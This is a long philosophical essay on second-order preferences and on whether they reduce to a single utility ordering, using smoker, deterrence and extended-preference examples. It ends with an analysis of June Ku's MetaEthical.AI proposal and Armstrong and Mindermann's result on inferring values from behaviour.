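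The table also shows that "she would prefer to prefer abstaining" is ambiguous. If her behaviour would change along with her preference, she is comparing 8 with 5, and she wants the new preference. If she is going to smoke anyway, she is comparing 0 with 5, and she would rather keep enjoying it. So she wants her preference to match her behaviour, ideally by abstaining. Another smoker might think it does her credit to dislike cigarettes even while she smokes them. If we change the 0 to a 6 to represent her view, she wants to prefer abstaining whatever she does. Both women would say they wish they preferred abstaining.

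Theorists cannot use this table if they hold a view common among economists, which Strohmaier and Messerli describe in *Preference Change*. On that view, someone strictly prefers one option to another if and only if she never chooses the other when both are available. A woman who prefers smoking could then abstain only if she had no cigarettes, and a woman who prefers abstaining could smoke only if she had no way to avoid it, so the 1 and the 0 would describe people who had no choice.

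A more general worry is that the reduction is too easy. The stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A violates transitivity, but a theorist could remove the violation by treating "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" as different outcomes. If theorists may always do this, transitivity rules nothing out, so they need evidence that a person cares about a detail before they add it to the description of her outcomes. For the smoker, the evidence might be that she would pay more for a cure that removes the craving than for one that only makes her too ill to smoke.

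### Neither a trump nor a bonus

If the second-order preference is just part of one ordering, it's hard to see why it should have special influence over what she does tonight. Mele doubted that self-control requires second-order desires, but he raised the possibility of a decision theory in which higher-order preferences override any competing lower-order ones. On a milder view, a first-order preference gets some extra weight if the person prefers to have it. Critics of both views hold that second-order preferences matter only to actions that change or maintain first-order ones.

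The four states help to explain why. Suppose the smoker lets her second-order preference override her craving and abstains tonight. If she still has the craving tomorrow, she has ended up with 1 when she could have had 5. She wanted to prefer abstaining, but she still prefers smoking and has gone without. Abstaining would satisfy a preference for abstaining, which she doesn't have.

Trumping also ignores how strongly a person holds each preference. A frugal woman with $500 might strongly prefer saving it to spending it, but have a faint wish, picked up from a more spontaneous friend, that she preferred spending. If the wish trumps the preference, she should spend the money, even though she would then have no savings and be no more spontaneous than before.

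Counting her wish as extra utility for spending, instead of letting it overrule her preference for saving, doesn't help. Suppose saving is worth 6 to her and spending 4, and a theorist adds 3 to spending because she would like to prefer it. Spending then has the higher total, 7 to 6, but the extra 3 doesn't correspond to anything she gets. If she would enjoy behaving like her friend for a day, that enjoyment is an ordinary benefit of spending, and the original 4 should have included it.

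A wish probably deserves more weight if the woman has thought hard about how she wants to live, but the extra weight comes from her considered judgement, as Watson had argued.

Second-order preferences do matter when the smoker considers a treatment. Suppose she loses 4 by going a month without cigarettes while still craving them, and then gets 8 a month instead of 5 if the treatment works. If it is certain to work, her gains exceed the loss after two more months. If it has a 40% chance of working and she would otherwise go back to smoking, her expected gain is 1.2 a month, and it takes four months. These are ordinary calculations of gains and losses, and the second-order preference affects them through the 8.

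The same reasoning covers preferences that people want to keep. A man who loves long novels may refuse to install a game on his phone, even though he would enjoy it, because he expects it to ruin his patience for reading. It also covers the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. If he will never eat them, he is better off not wanting them. On one view, a preference that has adapted to circumstances is rational as long as the person would endorse it on reflection, even if he never does reflect on it.

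### Must a rational agent prefer her own preferences?

According to another argument, Jeffrey's model can't describe the unwilling addict because, given some plausible assumptions, a minimally rational agent must prefer the first-order preferences she actually has. If so, an addict who disowns his craving is either irrational or doing something other than preferring to have a different preference.

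A simple calculation seems to support the conclusion. Suppose smoking is worth 5 to the smoker and abstaining is worth 3, whichever she prefers. If she prefers smoking, she will smoke and get 5, whereas if she came to prefer abstaining, she would abstain and get 3. By her own utilities, her current preference is better by 2.

The same holds with more options, because nobody can do better by her own utilities than by choosing what has the highest utility. Suppose nicotine gum is worth 4, and she will find two of the three options available, each pair being equally likely. Choosing by her own ordering gives her 5, 5 or 4, an average of about 4.7. Choosing by the reverse ordering gives her 4, 3 or 3, an average of about 3.3. Any other strict ordering gives her less than her own does. (If all three options were always available, she could be indifferent between her own ordering and one that swapped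 gum and abstaining, since she would smoke either way.)

The calculation assumes that she acts on whatever preference she has, judges the results by her present utilities, and cares about a preference only because of what it leads her to do. A critic should reject the last assumption. If she is ashamed of preferring to smoke, and the shame lowers her utility by 3, then preferring smoking gives her 5 − 3, or 2, while preferring abstaining still gives her 3. She would now rather have the preference for abstaining. She isn't confused about smoking, which is still worth 2 more to her than abstaining, with or without the shame.

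The calculation also leaves out people for whom an option is worth more if they want it. A man who dislikes opera may score an evening of it at −2 but think it would be worth 7 to him if he loved opera. He has no reason to go tonight, but he has a reason to wish he loved opera. The same is true of the smoker in the four-state table, for whom abstaining is worth 1 with the craving and 8 without it.

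A defender of the general claim would have to explain why it is irrational to care about one's preferences in these ways. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms don't supply a reason, because they don't limit what a consequence can include. But the defender can fairly say that shame and missed pleasure are not what Frankfurt had in mind. The unwilling addict feels that his craving isn't his own, not just that he would be better off without it, and assigning a lower utility to having it may not capture that.

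Another way out is to question whether the addict prefers the drug. Strohmaier and Messerli usually take a preference to be overall, meaning that it already counts everything the person cares about. If the addict thinks abstaining is best after counting everything, including his pain, then he prefers abstaining in this sense, although he craves the drug and takes it. He would then be complaining about a craving rather than a preference, and he could prefer all the preferences he has. This account fits the addict well, but it fits the contented heavy smoker less well, because she does think smoking is best for her, given her cravings.

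### Preferences that pay

The clearest exceptions to the claim that people should prefer their own preferences arise when others can tell what someone prefers and respond to it, rather than in cases involving shame or pleasure. *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (MacIntosh, 1992) discusses the leader of a nuclear power who wants as little harm as possible to come to anyone. An enemy will attack unless the leader would retaliate. But retaliating after an attack can only add to the harm, and the enemy knows that the leader hates harm.

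Suppose an attack does 100 units of harm and retaliation does another 100. If the enemy knows that the leader wouldn't retaliate, the chance of an attack is 20%, and the expected harm is 20. If the enemy knows that the leader would retaliate, the chance of an attack is 2%, and the expected harm is 4, because an attack and the retaliation would together do 200 units of harm. So the leader's hatred of harm gives him a reason to become someone who would retaliate.

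The philosopher David Gauthier thought that the leader should adopt a disposition to retaliate, and that acting on it would be rational even though it made things worse by the leader's own standards. Mark Vorobej replied that the leader can't rationally intend to do what would be irrational to do. MacIntosh's solution is for the leader to change his preferences so that, if attacked, he wants retaliation for its own sake. He would then retaliate because he prefers to, and he would satisfy the ordinary theory of rational choice both in adopting the preference and in acting on it.

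A person may prefer a thing for one of the usual reasons: it is objectively good, it has some feature she already likes, or it will bring about something else she wants. MacIntosh's leader has a further kind of reason, because he prefers retaliation on the grounds that having this preference will bring about the peace he wants.

MacIntosh argues that the leader need not drop the preference once deterrence has failed, even though he acquired it only to prevent an attack. A person can acquire a preference as a means to an end and still want its object for its own sake. By the time an attack comes, the leader's preferences have already changed, so he no longer has a standpoint from which to regret the change. But MacIntosh adds that the leader should come to prefer retaliating only against attackers whom the threat might have deterred, because some enemies would have attacked whatever he preferred.

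Millgram's car salesman could set aside his taste for useless extras because he remembered why he had acquired it. If the leader can do the same, an enemy who understands him should doubt the threat, and the plan fails. MacIntosh allows that people may be unable to adopt a basic preference directly, but points out that they might arrange conditioning that would produce one. The leader's conditioning would have to be strong enough that he could not set the preference aside even if he remembered why he had wanted it.

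If such a change is possible, it favours the reduction, because the leader's second-order preference follows entirely from his dislike of harm and his beliefs about the enemy. Before the change, he would rather show restraint than retaliate if an enemy attacked, and afterwards he would rather retaliate. The change must come before any attack if the threat is to deter. He acts rationally by each ranking while he has it, but the difficulty is that neither ranking provides a way to compare his satisfaction before the change with his satisfaction after it.

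### Broome on causes and objects

That comparison is easy to get wrong. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, distinguishes the things a person ranks from the things that cause her to rank them as she does. In his example, a person's preferences between comfort (c) and excitement (e) depend on her age (t):

U(c, e; t) = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

The older she is, the more she cares about comfort. The semicolon in her utility function U separates the things she has preferences about, comfort and excitement, from her age, which shapes those preferences. She prefers any change in comfort or excitement that raises U, but if a birthday raises U, we can't infer whether she likes getting older.

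To prove the point, Broome divides the function by t/100. At any given age this divides every utility by the same positive number, so it leaves her ranking at that age alone. The new function describes exactly the same preferences at every age. For a life with 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, the two functions give these values (using natural logarithms):

| Age | Original function | Divided by t/100 |
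|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.85 | 9.63 |
| 60 | 3.93 | 6.55 |

Her utility rises with age in one column and falls in the other, so we can't infer from either trend what she thinks of ageing. She may well have an opinion about it, since Broome accepts that people can have preferences about the causes of their preferences, but the formula doesn't include that opinion.

Broome found the mistake in an economic model of addiction by Menahem Yaari, who avoided it in later work. In a simplified version, a drinker's utility today is yesterday's whisky multiplied by today's whisky, plus today's bread. If she has 3 glasses of whisky and 6 slices of bread today, her utility is 12 if she drank 2 glasses yesterday and 18 if she drank 4. In Yaari's model, such an increase is good for her if nothing else gets worse. But dividing utility by yesterday's whisky leaves all her preferences between whisky and bread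 today unchanged, and her utility then falls from 6 to 4.5. Yesterday's drinking made her want whisky more, but it doesn't follow that it did her any good.

The same error could be made with the smoker's four states. Suppose a researcher measures her utilities while she has the craving and gets 5 for smoking and 1 for abstaining. After a cure he measures them again, gets 0 and 8, and concludes that the cure has raised her utility from 5 to 8. But the two sets of numbers represent different rankings. Halving the second set would describe her preferences after the cure equally well, and the cure would then seem to have lowered her utility from 5 to 4.

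The original table avoids this because all four numbers come from the ranking she has now, while she still smokes. To justify them, the researcher has to find out how she now ranks whole states, for example by offering her lotteries between a cure and other prizes. He can't get them by adding her satisfaction before the cure to her satisfaction after it. So the reduction survives Broome's objection, but only as an account of what she prefers at one time. If the cure also changes how she ranks the four states, her new ranking gives a second table, and neither table shows which one she should trust.

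### Preferring to be somebody else

Broome's main target was a theory about comparing the welfare of different people. Many economists held that we can know how well off someone is only through her preferences. But we can't tell from one woman's ranking of her own possible lives whether she is better off than her neighbour. The economist John Harsanyi and others hoped to make such comparisons using extended preferences, which rank ways of life together with the characteristics of the person who lives them. Adler describes an extended preference in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* as a ranking of "histories", each of which pairs an outcome with an individual.

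In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) illustrate the idea with two people in a restaurant. Makena prefers meat to fish, and Laurence prefers fish to meat. Each may also rank four richer alternatives, such as being Makena, with her preferences, and eating meat, or being Laurence, with his, and eating fish. If everyone ranked these alternatives the same way, we might be able to use the shared ranking to tell whether Makena is better off with her meat than Laurence is with his fish.

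Harsanyi argued that everyone's extended preferences must be the same. In Broome's reconstruction of the argument, each person's preferences have causes, such as genes, upbringing and education, and anyone subject to exactly the same causes would have the same preferences. A single function that takes all these causes as inputs therefore describes everybody's preferences, including their extended ones. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm concluded that people must have identical preferences once we count whatever makes them differ as part of what they rank.

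Broome replied that a function can be the same for everyone without describing a preference that everyone shares. A single rule might predict each person's favourite food from the place where she grew up, and people from different places would still have different favourites. Harsanyi's function likewise contains many rankings, one for each set of causes. Broome would rather be an academic, with an academic's outlook and pay, than a financial adviser with an adviser's outlook and pay, because he values adding to knowledge. He expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference. He knows that he would care less about knowledge if he were an adviser, but he is ranking the two lives by what he values now.

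Broome finds a different argument for agreement mixed in with the causal one. If he took on every characteristic of a particular adviser, nothing of his own personality would be left, so her life would be just as good for him as it is for her. The same goes for anyone else who imagines being her. If people prefer what would be better for them, they should all rank her life in the same place.

Broome accepts everything except the last step, and he rejects two arguments for it. The first is that a life is better for someone because she prefers it. His preference about being an adviser could then make the adviser's life better or worse, which is absurd. The second is that rational, well-informed people prefer whatever is in fact better for them. He and the adviser could then disagree only if one of them was irrational or badly informed, and he sees no reason to think so. They put different weights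 on knowledge and wealth, and he doubts that there is a fact about which are correct. In *Extended preferences* (1998), Broome concludes that economists should stop assuming that information about well-being can come only from preferences.

Defenders of extended preferences have mostly conceded that these preferences may differ from person to person. In one proposal, spectators rank other people's lives out of sympathy, meaning care and concern for them, and comparisons of welfare draw on many such spectators, who may disagree. This is more realistic than Harsanyi's view, but his derivation of utilitarianism needs every observer to have the same extended preferences. Without that agreement, it doesn't yield the usual rule of adding up everyone's utility.

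Greaves and Lederman defend the idea of an extended preference but not Harsanyi's use of it. They point out that "John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus" is good English. John can't choose to be either, but people can prefer things they can't choose, as when a sick man prefers being well though no treatment exists. In their view, extended preferences are just preferences. They grant that Makena can't be identical to Laurence, and look for an account of her preference that doesn't require this to be possible. The smoker's case is easier in this respect, because she can become someone who prefers abstaining and still be herself.

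Greaves and Lederman agree with Broome that people's extended preferences differ, and argue that a theory of welfare built on these preferences faces three unattractive possibilities. First, it may contradict people's preferences about their own lives. For example, if Makena thinks that being Laurence would be better with meat, and the theory adopts her view, it implies that meat is better for Laurence although he prefers fish. Second, the theory may leave a great many comparisons between people unresolved. Third, it may avoid both results by tying preferences to welfare in a way that Greaves and Lederman call holistic and ungrounded.

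Extended preferences can also be about oneself. The philosopher Voorhoeve separates a person's limited preferences, which compare situations while her way of evaluating them stays fixed, from her extended preferences, which also cover changes in how she evaluates things. The smoker's second-order preference is an extended preference. Voorhoeve argues that people can change their preferences about which preferences are good for them to have, and he treats this as an objection to equating welfare with preference satisfaction. A woman may quit smoking because she wants to be disciplined and then decide, once she is disciplined, that she was more fun before. Whether quitting was good for her then depends on whether we use her earlier or her later extended preferences.

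### Wanting to become someone else

People who want a different preference often want much more than that. In *Akrasia and the Desire to Become Someone Else*, González de Prado uses this to explain akrasia, which is acting against your own judgement of what is best. In his example, a woman has promised her flatmate to stay in and sort out the bills. She judges that she ought to stay in, but goes to the cinema because it will be fun.

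The philosopher Nuno Venturinha had suggested that such people aren't really sure what they ought to do. González de Prado objects that a woman who knows she is unsure shouldn't yet have judged that she ought to stay in, so Venturinha's suggestion explains a different case. On González de Prado's own account, which borrows from Lewis, the right thing to do from her point of view is what she desires to desire to do. She wants to be someone who is moved by promises, but she isn't yet, so she judges that she ought to stay in without being motivated to.

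On this account, a second-order desire can affect what someone does even when it fails to control the action in question. A man who thinks he ought to be vegetarian, but can't bring himself to give up meat, may go to talks about vegetarianism or read about conditions on farms, hoping to come to care more. According to the reduction, second-order preferences should matter in exactly this kind of action, one that changes other preferences. González de Prado goes further by also letting the second-order desire determine what is right from the person's own point of view. That brings back the problem of the woman who wants to want liquorice for $10,000, unless he limits the account to desires that she thinks are fitting.

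His description of the woman at the cinema is also too generous to her. He writes that, as the person she still is, she can't yet respond properly to her promise. If that is literally true, she looks more like Frankfurt's addict than a weak-willed person. Most people who go out when they ought to stay in could have stayed in, and have kept other promises on other evenings. Some of them also don't want to become a different person. She might think she ought to have done the bills, feel a little guilty on the bus home, and be happy to remain someone who sometimes goes to the cinema instead.

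## Specifying higher-order utility in a program, 2019 to 2021

A single table of utilities can describe both the smoker's craving and her wish to be rid of it, but her choices don't determine all the numbers in the table, and she may be wrong about herself. In 2019 June Ku proposed defining the numbers from the workings of the smoker's brain. Ku's project, MetaEthical.AI, is a computer program that specifies what a person values, including what she values about her own values, so that an artificial intelligence could take the result as its goal. The program serves as a definition and could not be run on a real person, because it assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it.

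### Why behaviour isn't enough

AIs that learn what people want usually do so by watching how people behave. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examined the best possible case for this method, in which the AI already knows a person's policy, meaning what she would do in every situation, and so has nothing more to learn about her behaviour.

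To infer her preferences from her policy, the AI has to split the policy into a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all her good sense and all her biases. The pair fits her if the planner, given R, returns exactly her policy.

Every possible reward function fits her, and the proof takes one line. Choose a planner that ignores the reward function and returns her policy regardless. Here are three of the accounts that fit a smoker who always accepts a cigarette:

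| Planner | Reward for smoking | Reward for abstaining | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | −1 | Smokes |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 1 | Smokes |
| Smokes whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Smokes |

The second row uses a general trick. If "she maximises R" fits a person's behaviour, so does "she minimises minus R". On that reading, the smoker loves abstaining and chooses wrongly every time. This reverses her ranking. It is therefore much worse than the usual freedom to change a utility function's zero and unit, which leaves her ranking unchanged.

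The silly accounts are not much more complicated than the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning "maximises R" into "minimises minus R" takes only two minus signs, so those two programs are about equally long. The account in the last row, "always return this policy", is among the simplest of all, because its program is barely longer than the policy itself. No account that fits can be much simpler than the policy, since running its planner on its reward function produces the policy.

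A sensible account of a person is probably longer, because it has to say how biased she is and in what way. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account would need figures for this, and people don't agree on what counts as a bias in the first place. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a well-known pair of gambles, their participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other side. Armstrong and Mindermann present the greater length of sensible accounts as a conjecture with evidence behind it. They do prove the rest, given a programming language in which operations such as putting a minus sign in front of something are short. (One could rig a language so that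 the sensible account had the shortest program, but then the rigging would be doing the work.)

They conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, about which preferences are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that observation alone can't supply these. People make such assumptions whenever they call a friend impulsive, and scientists make them too. In *Rational thoughts in neural codes*, Wu, Kwon and colleagues infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour by assuming that it acts rationally given its own understanding of the task. That assumption rules out the second row of the table. Applied strictly to people, it would also rule out the possibility that a smoker is acting against her better judgement.

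### From brain states to decisions

Ku (2019), in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, outlines how to derive a person's values from a full causal model of their brain, which contains far more than a policy. The outline restates in English what Ku first published as code.

The program uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notion of a causal model, which consists of variables and rules for how each depends on others. One can then compute what would have happened if a variable had been different. A model of the smoker's brain specifies what it does when someone offers her a cigarette and what it would have done if a certain group of cells had stayed inactive. The program starts with a rule for how the brain changes from one moment to the next and generates the larger model from that rule.

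The next ingredient is a decision algorithm, which describes the same brain in terms of credences (degrees of belief) and preferences. Its first-order utility function outputs decisions about what to do, and its higher-order utility functions output decisions about what to value or how to decide. Ku thus groups a person's ranking of the values she might have with her criteria for choosing criteria, though the two can diverge.

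A map then connects the two descriptions by assigning a decision state to each brain state. For example, an imaginary brain might have six states, where 1 and 2 count as "hungry", 3 and 4 as "eating", and 5 and 6 as "resting". Under the proposed algorithm, hunger leads to eating, eating leads to rest, and rest leads to hunger. If the brain's physics takes it from state 1 to state 3, there are two ways to find the next decision state. One is to let the brain run and translate the result, so 1 becomes 3, which means "eating". The other is to translate first and then run the algorithm, so 1 means "hungry", which leads to "eating". The brain implements the algorithm if both methods give the same result from every state, as they do here from state 1. But if state 4 led to state 1, the first method would give "hungry" and the second "resting", so the brain would not implement this algorithm. Ku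 draws here on the philosopher David Chalmers's work on when a physical system implements a computation.

Agreement alone is too easy to achieve. Label all six states "resting", give the algorithm the single rule that rest leads to rest, and the two routes never disagree. Or give each brain state a decision state of its own, and they can't disagree either. So Ku looks for the algorithm that does best by four further criteria:

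- Compression: it should describe how the brain changes much more briefly than a list of the brain's own transitions would. The three rules about hunger do this for six transitions, while one decision state per brain state saves nothing.
- Coherence: its credences should obey the laws of probability and fit the causal models it represents. An algorithm that gives rain a credence of 0.7 and no rain 0.5 does badly.
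- Instrumental rationality: its decisions should serve its utility functions, both first-order and higher-order.
- Ambition: it should explain as much of the brain as possible. The algorithm that only rests explains nothing.

The symbols in the algorithm also need meanings. In Ku's view, the simplest systems with beliefs or desires refer only to their own sensory states. A brain comes to refer to outside things when we can better explain its reasoning by attributing to it thoughts such as "the cause of this smell and that sight". So a state of the smoker's brain means "cigarette" because of its role in her reasoning, even if no cigarette is in the room.

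### A smoker with two sets of values

The last step defines the person's rational utility function. This is the one her decision algorithm would arrive at if it made better decisions and avoided unrelated distortions of value. For a toy agent, let the smoker have only two sets of values to choose from, and let a higher-order function score them:

| | Smoking | Abstaining | Higher-order score |
|---|---|---|---|
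| A smoker's values | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| An abstainer's values | 0 | 10 | 10 |

She currently holds the smoker's values, so her first-order decision is to smoke. Her best higher-order decision is to adopt the abstainer's values, by 10 to 2. If we could read the last column from her brain and apply it, the second row would be her rational utility function.

Ku first tried something like this, extracting a brain's criteria and operating on them directly, but came to think brains are too messy for it. The final version simulates every way the person's life might go on from here. It then combines her utility functions from those futures using a social welfare function, a rule for turning many people's preferences into one compromise. It weights each future by how good her higher-order decisions are in it, how free of distortion it is, and how likely it is.

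Suppose the smoker has three possible futures, and we multiply the three factors to get the weight of each. For the quality of her decisions, we can use the higher-order score of the values she ends up with, divided by 10.

| Future | Values she ends up with | Quality | Freedom from distortion | Likelihood | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks it over and changes | Abstainer's | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
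| She goes on as before | Smoker's | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| A head injury makes her hate smoke | Abstainer's | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Futures that rank abstaining first have a total weight of 0.28, and those that rank smoking first have 0.12, so the compromise ranks abstaining first, although she will most likely carry on smoking. The future with the head injury has very little weight because she reaches the better values in the wrong way.

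It is strange that likelihood matters so much. Suppose she had a 5% chance of thinking it over and an 85% chance of going on as before. Abstaining would then get 0.055 and smoking 0.17, so her rational values would be a smoker's. Two women could agree completely about which values are worth having and differ only in how often they have time to think, and the program would give them opposite values. Giving likelihood less weight would make unlikely futures count for more, including those in which someone talks her into almost anything, and the measure of distortion would have to exclude all of those.

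### The toy agent and the three tests

The domain of the higher-order function in the toy case is the two sets of values, and neither set's score depends on the 10s and 0s inside it. In this respect the function is closer to a utility function about utility than Alice's, which took Bob's utility as an input but ranked allocations. For a real brain, the domain is much larger and harder to list because it has to contain every set of values the brain can represent, along with ways of deciding.

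With only two items, the ordering is unlikely to be wrong, but the numbers are harder to justify. If we know only that she ranks the abstainer's values above the smoker's, the scores of 10 and 2 are arbitrary. Even if she also ranked lotteries over sets of values in line with the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, we could add 10 to both scores and they would represent the same preferences. But with scores of 20 and 12, the smoker's values would have 60% of the top score instead of 20%. The future in which she goes on as before would then get a weight of 0.36, and smoking would come first. Whoever fills in the weights therefore has to choose a rule that doesn't depend on where the scale's zero is, such as giving the worst set of values 0 and the best 1. In the toy case, that rule gives no weight to the future in which she goes on as before.

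In principle, the proposal could separate a wish to be different from a wish to live longer, which choices of menus and treatments couldn't do. With a complete causal model of a person's brain, one could test whether the higher-order score affects her values by altering only the part of the brain identified as that score and computing whether she would then come to hold different values. The test is hopeless in practice because no one has such a model, and Ku has described the computing time in terms of exponentials of exponentials. The code also uses the length of the shortest program, which can't be computed even with unlimited time, although Ku thinks a finite approximation would do.

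### Whether the brain settles it

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example that favours looking inside an agent. A woman playing poker holds a full house, kings over tens. Her opponent can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. She has to fold or call, and she calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, judge from his manner that he has the tens, and hope to flatter him by letting him win a big pot. Her call fits both reward functions, even though they are exact opposites in this hand.

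Suppose a poker player is a program whose code we can read. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half, so she wants money. In the other, she estimates it from her opponent's behaviour and calls if it is below half, so she wants him. We can infer her preferences this way only if the variable with a name like "chance of winning" really stands for her chance of winning, and nobody has named the variables in a brain.

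Ku's map is meant to do the naming, so it matters whether it can go wrong in the same way. One can put a minus sign in front of every utility in the best algorithm for the smoker's brain and have the algorithm choose the lowest. Each brain state still goes to the same decision state, apart from the signs, so the two routes still agree. The new description is as short, give or take a few symbols, and explains as much. Of the four criteria, only instrumental rationality rules it out, because the agent would always pick what it likes least. One can also reverse only the higher-order scores. A woman who thinks it over and adopts an abstainer's values would then have done so even though a smoker's values were better by her own standards. Again, only instrumental rationality, this time in the higher-order function, rules out that reading.

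The criteria get around the result by including the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said an observer would need, not by using extra data. They also make that assumption explicit, which most methods of inferring people's mental states don't do.

It is less clear that the criteria exclude an agent that just values doing whatever it does. Applied to behaviour, this account leaves most of the brain unexplained, so it does badly on ambition. But someone could instead treat each change of brain state as an action and assign a utility of 1 to whichever change occurs. This version makes the agent perfectly rational, explains everything, and is hardly longer than the shortest description of the brain. The criteria exclude it only if the required form of a decision algorithm strictly limits what counts as an action and what a utility function may score.

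The demand for rationality also creates a problem with Frankfurt's unwilling addict. His brain hardly ever produces the change he wants, so an algorithm in which he is content with his craving makes him more rational than one in which he hates it and fails every day to change it. The causal model might still prevent this misreading if his brain visibly works out that the craving ought to go and something else then blocks the result, because an algorithm without that inner struggle would leave part of his brain unexplained. Whether it does depends on how much ambition counts against rationality.

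### Whether values about values are still values

Ku posted the outline on a forum in November 2019. A commenter asked what "values" are in the model if they are separate from the utility function, and how anyone could measure whether a change in them was a distortion. Ku answered that the optimal decisions in question are the higher-order outputs that maximise higher-order utility, so they are decisions about what to value or how to decide rather than what to do.

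This didn't satisfy the commenter, who asked what utility consists of here. Some people ground it in happiness or meaning, economists often measure it in money, and the commenter was inclined to ground it in minimising prediction error, the gap between what a mind expects and what it perceives. Higher-order processes might let one ignore such details for a while, but the commenter argued that the abstractions must eventually be embodied in something specific to describe reality well, since meta-values are "still values/preferences/utility functions".

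Ku replied that the research is officially metaethical, in that it specifies how an AI should identify a person's higher-order utility functions, but not what those functions are in humans. Unofficially, Ku suspects that they amount to some form of reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person has adjusted her principles and her judgements about particular cases to each other until they fit together. The functions would then imply that she should change her values in that direction.

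The commenter is right that a higher-order utility function is still a utility function, and Ku doesn't deny this. In Ku's scheme it has the same form as the first-order function and must be rational in the same way, but it scores different things. The demand for something specific can be read in two ways, and the scheme meets one of them. If the question is what makes it true that the smoker scores an abstainer's values at 10, the scheme gives a specific answer, which is the state of her brain and the map that interprets it. If the question is what utility is made of, Ku can decline to answer, as von Neumann and Morgenstern could, because the numbers only represent how the smoker values things such as happiness and money.

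Still, the commenter had found a real gap, because the outline explains how to look for higher-order utility functions but never gives an example of one. Ku suggests only reflective equilibrium, which would be hard to write down as a list of scores. It also isn't obvious that ordinary people have higher-order utility functions. The smoker may have a firm wish about cigarettes but no general standard for choosing values, and an algorithm that looks for such a standard might wrongly attribute one to her.

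### What counts as a distortion

Much depends on the weight for freedom from distortion, and the commenter questioned it most. What is a bias in one person may be a taste in another. The commenter suggested that much of what makes someone who she is lies in her distortions, and that removing them all might leave the same perfectly rational agent in every case.

Ku defines a distortion as any change in value that doesn't come from satisfying the person's own higher-order criteria. Ku expects this to cover noise, biases and mere associations, though they are not part of the definition. The weight is needed because the program has to simulate a person's future in some set of circumstances, which will themselves influence the person's values. Without such a correction, Ku says, the program could end up with the values of a stranger. For example, a simulated smoker who spends ten years next to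 a perfume factory may come to hate all strong smells, and that change would mostly reflect the factory's influence. The weight is not meant to catch every kind of irrationality.

This answers part of the worry about uniqueness. Distortions are changes, so a woman's current quirks are part of the starting point. If she loves coffee because her grandmother smelled of it, the program keeps that love unless it conflicts with her own standards. Ku adds that few norms, if any, are common to all agents. Human norms probably overlap a good deal because humans share an evolutionary history, and even people with the same norm can end up with different values if the norm takes their present state into account. But the line between quirks and distortions is a little arbitrary, since a taste she picked up by association last year counts as hers, while the same taste picked up the same way in a simulated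 next year counts as a distortion.

The commenter also asked whether a higher-order criterion could itself be a distortion. Ku said no, even if the person ends up rejecting it. A rejected criterion is more like a reason that other reasons have overruled. Judging whether it is rational requires another criterion, unless it can be applied to itself, so the regress of criteria arises again within one person.

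Armstrong and Mindermann had met a similar problem when starting from behaviour. In an appendix they imagine an AI that can force a person into new behaviour, by means ranging from manipulative advertising to brain surgery. An observer can then say either that she is still rational and has new preferences, or that her old preferences remain but have been overridden. Both accounts fit everything she does. They suggest saying that the AI has overridden her preferences when it puts her in a situation where she does badly by the preferences the observer attributes to her. They point out that this test has no natural baseline, so an AI that merely fails to make her perfectly rational also counts as overriding her preferences. Ku's definition depends on how a change comes about, not on how well she does afterwards, so it can count ordinary confusion as her own. But applying it requires first knowing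 her criteria, which come from the disputed reading of her brain.

In the discussion of a talk Ku gave in 2021, a commenter raised the hardest case, asking what the algorithm would do with someone who wants to freeze her moral views. People's moral views seem to depend heavily on the status games they play, and some of those games reward people for refusing to reconsider. Ku replied that such influences are biases, which the program avoids by following only the paths on which people reason correctly from their own norms. First-order views count for little unless the standards people appeal to in reflection endorse them. Ku thought the problem was worse for a rival proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, which simulates the whole person, biases included, and might leave her stuck with her blind spots or slowly turn her into someone else.

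That answer is good if the wish to freeze is a product of the game. But a devout man may hold, as his highest standard, that he must never revise his faith. He reasons correctly from that standard and refuses to reconsider. On Ku's definition, nothing has distorted his values, so the program should leave them unchanged. Some readers will think this is right, and others will think the program has made a mistake permanent.

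### Rankings that leave out lotteries

A commenter raised another, more technical objection to the 2019 outline. The social welfare function returned a complete ranking of outcomes, with no meaningful distances between them. The commenter asked how it would choose between the middle outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. A ranking of outcomes alone can't settle that choice, as the squared ice-cream example showed, and an AI that acts in the real world faces gambles all the time. Ku accepted the objection, calling it a nice catch, and said that the utility functions would probably have to rank lotteries over outcomes.

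That is the standard fix for one person, but it raises new problems for the compromise between people. Because there are infinitely many lotteries, counting the pairs on which two rankings disagree is no longer enough to compare them. The compromise also requires putting different people's utilities on a common scale, as with rival moral theories.

The same commenter noticed that the compromise depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. Suppose thirteen people rank a park, a pool and a library. Five rank them park, pool, library. Four rank them pool, library, park, and four rank them library, park, pool. Let the compromise be the ranking with the fewest total disagreements, where a disagreement is a pair that a person ranks the other way round. Now suppose the park could have green or blue benches, nobody cares which, and we list the two versions as separate outcomes.

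| Compromise | Disagreements with one park | Disagreements with two parks |
|---|---|---|
| Park, pool, library | 16 | 28 |
| Library, park, pool | 18 | 27 |
| Pool, library, park | 18 | 32 |

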